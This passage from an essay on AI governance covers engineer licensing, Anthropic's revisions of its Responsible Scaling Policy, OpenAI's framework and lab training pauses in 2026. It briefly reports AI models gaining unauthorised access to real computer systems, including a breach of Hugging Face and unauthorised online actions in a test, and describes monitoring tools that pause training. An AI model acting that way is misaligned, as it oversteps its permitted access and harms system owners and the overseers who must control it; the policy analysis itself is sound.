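| Appoint an ethics officer | Let the officer stop a release, and report every case in which someone overrules the officer |
| Adopt a procedure for bias testing | Report error rates for each group on test data that the regulator chooses |
| Document how the team reduced risks | Let an outside auditor repeat a sample of the tests |

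If the company doesn't see the regulator's test data in advance, it can't pass by choosing easy pictures. Rules that rely on such tests cost more to enforce, because the regulator must collect the data and employ people who understand the results. They also require lawmakers to decide openly which kind of fairness they want, which may be one reason laws are often vague.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

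Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes giving authority to engineers. Anyone who builds commercial AI would need a licence, which would require standardised training and proof of competence. Independent professional bodies would write technical and ethical rules and could suspend or expel members who broke them. People harmed by an engineer's careless work could sue for malpractice. Sharma wants to build the professional institutions that Mittelstadt argued medicine has and AI development lacks.

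Sharma's main example is AI tools for COVID-19. Hundreds appeared within months, some after only four weeks of building and testing. Studies found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested them and concluded that none was ready for real patients, but hospitals were already using some. Under her proposal, such errors in a life-or-death product would count as malpractice.

A licence could also make it easier for engineers to refuse work. At present, if an engineer objects to a task, a manager can give it to a colleague who doesn't. If that colleague would also risk losing a licence, reassigning the work no longer solves the manager's problem. Sharma points out that professions sometimes require their members to refuse. The American Medical Association, for instance, forbids doctors to take part in torture.

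The history of medicine gives the proposal some support. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. Lawsuits and public distrust pushed doctors towards licences, longer courses and entrance exams. Accounting is less encouraging. Sharma describes accountants raising their standards after successive financial crises, but those crises include Enron's collapse in 2001 and the crash of 2008, long after accounting became a licensed profession. After Enron, the US Congress had to pass a new law.

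A practical objection to licensing is that it is unclear who would need a licence. In the comments under Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), one reader suggested enforcing the idea through insurance requirements, and another replied, "Define 'engineer'." Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether an employee of the Norwegian marketplace who connected a ready-made model to its website was practising AI engineering.

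Malpractice law also requires a standard of care, and Sharma would base it partly on what the profession customarily does. If most teams skip fairness tests, that custom would protect an engineer who skipped one. The professional bodies Sharma proposes could set a higher standard, but they would have to settle disputes that engineers can't resolve on technical grounds, such as whether a lender owes people equal error rates or equally reliable flags.

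Licensing can also protect a profession's members from competition, which gives them an interest in making entry difficult. The cost of training and insurance would fall hardest on start-ups and self-taught developers. Sharma instead expects licensing to weaken the largest companies' hold on the field. Whether it would depends on who writes the entry rules, and large companies can most easily spare staff to help write them.

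Even a conscientious licensed engineer would control only part of a product, and executives would still set the budget and the launch date. All Tech Is Human's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* points out that an engineer can reduce some discriminatory outputs but can't change a business model that puts engagement before accuracy.

A narrower version would avoid some of these problems. The law could require a licence only for the person who approves the release of a dangerous system, much as a qualified engineer signs the plans for a bridge. This would give the launch gate legal force. Company X's safety manager could then tell the sales director that approving a version of SMIRK that had failed its test would mean losing the licence, and that any licensed replacement would face the same risk.

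## What happened to detailed commitments at the largest AI labs?

No licensed engineer can block a release at the largest AI labs, but several labs have set their own conditions that a model must meet before release. A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

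The RSP is a good case for studying what happens to a detailed commitment when it becomes hard to keep, because Anthropic publishes each version with its reasons for the changes. Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026.

### The original if-then commitments

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in its announcement of version 3.0. If a model knew enough biology to help people create dangerous weapons, then the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.)

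Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it was hard to know what models several generations away would need. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, the company would pause development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

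The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard for chemical and biological weapons, its researchers developed better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous user requests and model answers. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the RSP, but he is less sure it was worth the effort.

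### Exact numbers that became judgements

The first version of the policy contained some very specific requirements, and Anthropic soon missed a few. In 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and published the results in a log of updates that it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

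Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for a three-day delay. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had made teams rush. It also dropped several numerical rules, including one that testers should use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. The new version instead required testers to match the effort they would expect from a real attacker.

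These changes may well have improved the tests, but they also made compliance harder for outsiders to check. It is easy to tell whether three months have passed, but judging how hard an attacker would try takes expertise and access. In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic replaced rules with standards, and it made itself responsible for judging whether it had met them.

In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. This change had less to do with better testing. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one made little difference. The argument is plausible, but the company eased the requirement just as it was about to apply.

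### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Its strictest security recommendation refers to a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 4 on that scale is roughly the protection needed against theft by government hackers.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses | No general commitment to pause |
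| ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic must keep them or improve on them |
| Security against governments' hackers | A commitment for future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks of misalignment | No such duty at this level |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

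Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company has to estimate the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund know of no other leading AI company that does this in a structured way.

The Roadmap is a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic describes them as "ambitious, yet achievable" and grades its own progress. By early April, Anthropic had met an easy goal, which only required it to start its "moonshot" research projects on security, and it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A harder goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached that goal on 6 October, almost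 three months early. By its own assessment, a voluntary target led to a concrete result, although nobody can say whether a binding one would have led to more.

Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to write a formal explanation of how it was managing the risk of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not hiding the problem, but it no longer had to decide whether its next model had reached the threshold.

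Version 3.0 also removed references to cyber operations, which the company had been actively assessing but had never made a formal category. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were both dealing with models that had broken into real computer systems.

### What Anthropic said it could not do alone

One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the rewrite was that the thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't convincingly argue that the risk is low. It can't convincingly argue that the risk is high either, because passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

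When Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, its policy sensibly had it apply the stricter safeguards anyway, as it did with ASL-3. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and the possibility that a model has crossed one is a weak argument for that.

Politics was another reason. When Anthropic wrote version 3.0, it thought governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, and it saw little progress towards federal rules in the US.

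The company also doubted that it could meet the requirements for more advanced models. RAND's highest security level, level 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers this "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it will require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to reach the higher levels within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by releasing models only in very limited settings.

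Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely. It rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and instead moved the requirements into a list of recommendations for everyone. The underlying argument was that if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones set the pace. Whether competition can justify a weaker commitment is a separate question.

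The evidence for Anthropic's three reasons is uneven. There is good evidence that the biology tests are ambiguous and that level 5 security is hard to achieve. The case is less clear for level 4 security, which Anthropic also moved to the recommendations even though RAND does not call it impossible.

### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky's defence is that the old commitments gave Anthropic bad incentives. Announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered enormously expensive security work or a long pause, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't quite crossed it. A company can describe the risk more candidly when doing so doesn't trigger such consequences. Company X's product manager faced a similar problem with SMIRK, because delaying the launch for another test would have cost the manager a bonus.

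He also argues that targets work best when staff believe they can reach them. Everyone involved in the classifiers could see what success would look like, but when preparing for ASL-4, people thought the goal was out of reach and put effort into debating what the policy required. He thinks a voluntary pause was never one of the policy's main aims, and he regrets that the first version gave such a strong impression of committing to one unilaterally.

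Critics say people had good reason to form that impression. Some say that Anthropic's own employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people chose jobs because of it. They accept that a policy can change as a company learns more, but they expected the safeguards to change, not the promise to stop. They argue that a commitment means little if a company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

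Both sides can appeal to the text. The old policy did have an escape clause, in a footnote. In the original version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

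Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the clause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the situation Anthropic fears, in which it stops while less careful developers race ahead, "has not yet arisen". The critics therefore seem to be right that Anthropic withdrew a promise before the circumstances arose in which it had reserved the right to do so. Karnofsky replies that waiting would have meant months more work towards goals nobody expected to meet.

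Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to accept it. They describe three options: Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and add new forms of transparency. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

They still list several concerns. A pause would have been a much stronger warning than a report that concludes the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead. Other companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, so they may copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level.

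Version 3.0 replaced decision detail with reporting detail, the distinction drawn earlier for SMIRK. The old policy specified a result that would require Anthropic to pause the work. Now Anthropic must explain such a result in a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide what to do. These reports can still influence decisions. Karnofsky has seen staff hesitate to loosen a safeguard because they would have to explain it in the next report.

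### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, which depend on what its competitors do. They apply only to "highly capable" models, the company's term for AI that could take over or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
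| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

Anthropic's commitments to delay apply when it is clearly winning the race or when everyone in the race is careful. They don't apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation the company says it expects. A single lab with poor safeguards releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. The company also needs good evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and competitors have little reason to provide it.

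A lot depends on what "highly capable" means, which Anthropic has found hard to settle. Since October 2024 it has introduced a threshold for AI research, split it in two, replaced both parts with one, clarified that one and revised it again. Under version 3.4 of July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

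To explain the doubling, the company gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so progress is ninefold. At double speed, two years of progress fit into one, and the factor is 9 × 9 = 81.

The latest revision makes the threshold harder to cross in one important case. If human researchers alone would now progress at half their former speed, and AI tools bring them back to that speed, AI is doubling the rate of progress. But the overall rate hasn't changed, so the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic defines it this way because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement rather than steady progress. The definition is coherent, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the strongest remaining commitments take effect.

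The same threshold applies to compulsory outside review. Anthropic must get an independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't assess the conclusions. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to ask for a review at any time.

Anthropic's rules on internal authority are stronger than any that the ethics staff in the last section had. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on training and release. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must both approve. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. An outside firm reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a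 year, but it doesn't assess whether the resulting decisions were good. Version 3.4 narrowed one of these checks. Every employee with regular clearance used to receive the full Risk Report, but now at least 200 must receive it and the rest get a version with minimal deletions.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI had already announced that it might adjust its safety framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

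OpenAI's clause applies only if a competitor releases something dangerous. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical article from The AI Downside, describes it too broadly, as permission to lower the bar if a rival ships first. The clause is also narrower than the escape clause in the second version of Anthropic's framework, which could apply while a competitor was still training its model. The article's broader criticism is harder to answer. Each lab writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges its own compliance, so OpenAI would also decide whether the clause's conditions had been met.

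In July 2026, the NPR story *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) reported that an outside review had found leading AI companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols. The review was probably the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published the same week by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the index. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that the index found companies reversing bans on military use and abandoning red lines. Anthropic still ranked first overall and led in five of the six areas, including safety frameworks, so a company can evidently weaken its main commitment and remain ahead of the others.

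### Two attempts to measure compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary pledges they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. It turned the pledges into 30 indicators and based the scores on what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54%, but only 17% for the pledge to secure model weights.

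A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may protect its weights well without saying so, and publishing every detail of its defences would help thieves. But it can disclose that an outside firm has tested its security without revealing how the security works. If it discloses nothing, the public can't tell good security from none, and outsiders can do very little to hold the company to its pledge.

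The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their large general-purpose models, such as what data they trained on and how people use the products. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the drop can't be read as an 18-point decline in openness because the researchers also changed the indicators and added new companies. For example, if ten companies still averaged 58 and three newcomers scored 20 each, the overall average would fall to 49 without any company becoming less open.

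IBM scored 95 on the new indicators, which suggests that a company in its position can meet them. IBM isn't competing to build the most powerful model, and it sells largely to businesses that want to know what they are buying, so disclosure probably hurts it less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Cases in which a lab did stop

By the summer of 2026, labs were pausing work after all, though mostly not because a framework required it.

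OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after several of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. It told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that breach. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also mentions a finding about an unreleased model called Astra. According to the newsletter Pondero AI's *OpenAI paused Astra training. Anthropic raised its misalignment alarm* (2026), Astra was approaching the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If so, this is the closest a framework has come to stopping a lab's training because of what a model might do. But the breach makes it hard to know whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

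For some, the pause lasted more than two weeks. On 21 August, Heath reported in *Will Anthropic slow down* (2026) that OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with rewards for success, was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that around the same time OpenAI was rewriting a safety document, apparently the same framework, that dated mostly from 2023.

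Anthropic's pauses followed incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases because an outside testing environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by September.

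The incidents also produced some very specific new rules, so some of the labs' day-to-day controls became stricter even as their broad promises became more flexible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes monitoring tools at OpenAI that alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the training pauses automatically. This rule has the kind of decision detail found in the SMIRK rule, with a trigger, a time limit and a consequence. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person.

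Fortune reported that OpenAI's controls would add 20% to the computing needed for some aspects of training. Heath explains that the 20% applies only to the computing OpenAI monitors. If OpenAI monitored half of its internal computing, the total would rise by 10%. Experts also told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face breach had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing.

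Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the leading labs, "not just ad hoc decisions". If-then commitments were supposed to provide that predictability.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier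 model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as willing to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

Anthropic gave up a lot to do this. Amodei wrote that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and if Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, and in August Heath had expected investors to react strongly if a listed company slowed down the way OpenAI did. The timing therefore makes the decision look less like an empty gesture. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI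 models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Outsiders can't easily check what the delay changed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company might well expose a false claim this public. That is reasonable, but a published threshold and an outside auditor would be better evidence than the absence of a whistleblower.

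The delay also complicates the case for version 3.0. Anthropic had argued in February that it could not promise to stop alone, yet in November it slowed down alone. This was consistent, since the company had given up only the obligation to stop, and it stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Still, the episode suggests that Anthropic could tolerate a delay of several weeks, and that it could perhaps have kept a commitment to short delays while dropping the open-ended one.

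### New promises and new deadlines

Amodei now wants governments to impose much of what Anthropic stopped promising. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company that blames competition for its weaker commitments ought to push harder for regulation. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Axios also reported the likely objection that strict rules would protect Anthropic's own position.

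Amodei (2026) went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out principles for a law on advanced AI, including tests, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the labs with access like an employee's. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also proposed blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve accordingly. This is the original if-then commitment, except that it would bind every company and Anthropic could not rewrite it. He hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, but for now they depend on its management.

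AI companies also made joint voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six have to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

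This promise is easier to check than most of those in the safety frameworks, because anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. It is also easy to meet without changing much. AstraZeneca's auditors tested no models, and an auditor at an AI lab could likewise rely on interviews and documents. How much the audits change will depend largely on whether the standards let auditors run their own tests and on what happens when a model fails one. Those standards are due on January 31, and Anthropic plans to start its delayed training that month, so the training may begin before they exist.

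## When is "too burdensome" a good reason to weaken a requirement?

Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause partly because it thought a careful company should not have to stop alone. Much smaller companies make similar complaints about bias tests and paperwork. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The requirement costs developers a lot.
2. Developers don't follow requirements that cost them a lot.
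3. A requirement that developers don't follow protects nobody.
4. Therefore, whoever wrote the requirement should relax it.

The first three steps all need evidence. For step 1, a company should subtract from the claimed burden any work it would have done anyway, such as checking that its model is accurate. Step 2 needs evidence that the burden is why people don't comply. Nahar and colleagues watched data scientists do the minimum even with ready-made templates and personal coaching, so reducing the burden may not increase compliance. Step 3 is an exaggeration, because a test that only a third of teams run still protects the people affected by those teams' products.

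The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that the relaxed requirement would protect people at least as well as the original. Suppose a full bias test finds 80% of serious faults, but only 30% of teams run it. If faults are equally common in all teams' products, the test finds 24% of them. If a shorter test finds only 50% of the faults in the products it covers, more than 48% of teams must run it for the change to be an improvement. It would find 30% of all faults if 60% of teams ran it, but only 20% if 40% did. Keeping the full test and enforcing it with a launch gate may be better than relaxing the requirement, since getting half the teams to run the full test would find 40% of the faults.

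### Impossible or merely unlikely

Companies often call a requirement infeasible, which sounds much stronger than "expensive". Political philosophers have tried to define feasibility because people so often dismiss reforms as infeasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could bring it about. They distinguish a categorical test, which rules options out, from a comparative test, which ranks them.

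Lawford-Smith (2012) explains in *Understanding Political Feasibility* what each kind of test should take into account. Only a hard constraint can rule something out completely. Some hard constraints are permanent, such as the laws of logic, and the lender in the earlier example faces one. If two groups default at different rates, no model can have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags for them, unless it never flags a good payer or never catches a defaulter. A framework that demanded both would have to change, however much money the lender had.

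Other hard constraints are temporary. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese now but could learn it by taking a class. A team with no pictures of wheelchair users can't test its pedestrian detector on them this afternoon but may be able to next month. Anyone who claims that something is infeasible therefore needs to say when it is infeasible.

Soft constraints, such as an unfavourable economy or culture, only make success less likely. Lawford-Smith measures this graded kind of feasibility as

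SF(O) = P(O | max A)

The feasibility of an outcome is its probability if somebody takes the best available action. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of finishing a test before launch if it hires two testers, and a 10% chance if it asks its engineers to fit the test in. The feasibility of finishing on time is 80%, even if the company doesn't intend to hire anybody.

The formula assumes that the agent tries, so the agent's own reluctance doesn't make anything less feasible. Lawford-Smith doesn't want to let people "off the moral hook" just because they are unlikely to do what they should. Other people's reluctance does make things less feasible. North Korea's leader could easily let people leave, but while he refuses, it is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants. The effort required doesn't affect feasibility, because something can be very hard to do and still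 be feasible.

*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* contains the objection that this approach, by assuming that people try, leaves out whatever stops them from trying. This matters in companies, where an engineer who wants to fix a problem may be afraid to raise it.

### Who is unable to act?

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviews with 21 of them. One interviewee's manager wanted an app to track workers' locations at all times, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The interviewee suggested switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but said the change was "too much work" and refused to approve it.

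The manager's refusal constrained the engineer, but it was the company's choice. A company therefore can't prove that a requirement is infeasible by showing that its engineers couldn't meet it. Somebody has to ask whether a person with more authority or a larger budget could have.

Many of the practitioners also had personal reasons to keep quiet. Some had families to support, and one described how people on American work visas may have to find a new job quickly or leave the country if they lose their job. Another interviewee proposed a way to keep people from being wrongly denied insurance because of rounded map coordinates. The client didn't care, and the interviewee's manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work as instructed. But refusal sometimes worked. A man who worked on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update, and told his manager to write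 him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update.

One machine-learning researcher used the burden argument to make a product safer. He worried that his project, which identified people from pictures of their faces, could lead to biased results and surveillance. He told managers that his team lacked the staff and resources for it. The project changed to an easier task, checking whether two pictures show the same person. So people can use a complaint about resources to hide either an ethical objection or a lack of interest in ethics.

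Widder and colleagues looked for people who had ethical concerns, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Regret alone doesn't show that they tried to change the project or that anybody stopped them.

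### Four claims behind the word "infeasible"

A company that calls a requirement infeasible may be making any of four claims, which call for different evidence and different responses.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to do it | Serious attempts that failed | Research, with limits on the product in the meantime |
| This firm can't afford it | The firm's accounts and a price for the work | Financial relief, shared data or ready-made tools |
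| No firm can do it alone | Sales lost to rivals that don't do it | The same rule for all competitors |
| The firm would rather not | Similar firms that already do it | Enforcement, if the requirement is worth its cost |

If nobody knows how to meet a requirement, a deadline won't help much. But many requirements only set a condition for releasing a product, and a company can always satisfy those by waiting, though it may not be able to meet the condition and release the product this year. How long to wait depends partly on the danger. It may be reasonable to release a music recommender before anyone has a good way to explain its suggestions, but much less reasonable to do the same with a system that chooses medical treatment. A missing method may also turn up later. Morley and colleagues argue that people who call ethical machine learning impossible confuse the way things are with the way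 they can be. Their warning is fair, but a particular method may still not arrive in time.

A firm that can't afford a requirement may have a stronger case. Lawford-Smith treats the limit of an organisation's budget, including whatever it can beg or borrow, as a hard constraint. A start-up with €20,000 left and no lender can't spend €35,000 on a framework. But a company that would have to cancel an advertising campaign to pay for a test has not reached that limit.

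For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) spoke to 17 people who handled ethics at well-known technology companies or had made it a personal mission. Some thought smaller or newer companies couldn't be expected to develop their own ethics practices because they weren't yet profitable enough. They hoped start-ups could adopt tools that others had paid to develop. All 17 worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees, so they were viewing start-ups from outside, but their view fits the earlier calculation in which set-up made up 91% of a start-up's hours. If a firm can't afford to find out whether its product injures people even with such tools, it shouldn't be selling the product.

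An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if it follows rules that "kind of don't even exist". Suppose two companies each earn €1 million a year, and a fairness test costs €50,000. If only one company runs the test, it will launch later and lose another €200,000 to its rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | €950,000 | €750,000 |
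| Company doesn't test | €1,200,000 | €1,000,000 |

The company earns €250,000 more by skipping the test, whatever the rival does. If a law requires both to test, each loses only €50,000. A company that sincerely believes it can't act alone should therefore welcome a well-designed common rule. If it opposes every version of the rule, competition is probably not its main objection.

Finally, a firm may be able to meet a requirement but not want to. In Lawford-Smith's terms, that unwillingness doesn't make the requirement any less feasible. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees suggested making a virtual-reality product usable by people with one hand, as a well-known competitor had done. The response was "nobody asked for it". The competitor's product showed that the feature was possible, though it could have cost the interviewee's company a different amount. Similarly, IBM's high transparency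 score shows that such a score is possible, but the cost of achieving it could be different for other firms.

A firm that is reluctant to meet a requirement can still be right to object to it. Lawford-Smith points out that something can be feasible but not worth the burden. If a firm has good evidence that a requirement does nothing useful, it should argue that openly instead of calling the requirement infeasible, and lawmakers should drop the requirement.

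### The case for lighter frameworks

People who accept that AI causes harm can still argue that developers have limited time for ethics and that a long framework wastes it. Suppose a team has 60 hours before a launch. Its framework has 100 questions that take half an hour each and a bias test that needs 29 hours of labelling, for a total of 79 hours. The team may well drop the test, because that saves the most time and an unanswered question is easier to notice than a missing experiment. Removing 40 questions that never affect a decision would cut the total to 59 hours, leaving enough time for the test.

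Pointless requirements can also make people cynical about useful ones. A senior leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if an ethics process is a roadblock with no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". If a company makes the process compulsory, employees might concentrate on finishing the form. Metcalf and colleagues worry that checklists and software packages can give teams an "illusion of completion", so that they believe they have dealt with ethics and stop thinking about it.

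They compare this with Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA's engineers and managers had developed their risk procedures responsibly, but over time they came to define the situation in a way that let them carry on despite repeated evidence that something was wrong. A company with a thick file of completed assessments could become comfortable with its risks in the same way.

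Heavy frameworks also favour large firms, which can spread the set-up costs over many products. The German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2026), complains that the EU designed its enforcement for large multinationals and put European start-ups at a disadvantage. The association represents companies that would gain from lighter rules, but the calculation for the start-up with one system supports its point that the burden is heavier for small firms.

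These are good reasons to remove questions that don't affect decisions and to help small firms with set-up, but much weaker reasons to drop a test that finds faults.

### The case against relief

A firm that reports a burden usually benefits if the burden is reduced, and it knows more about its own costs than a regulator does. KI Bundesverband quotes a representative of a mid-sized company who described investing "enormous resources". The representative may be sincere, but "enormous" could mean 500 hours or 5,000, and some of the work may have been useful to the company anyway.

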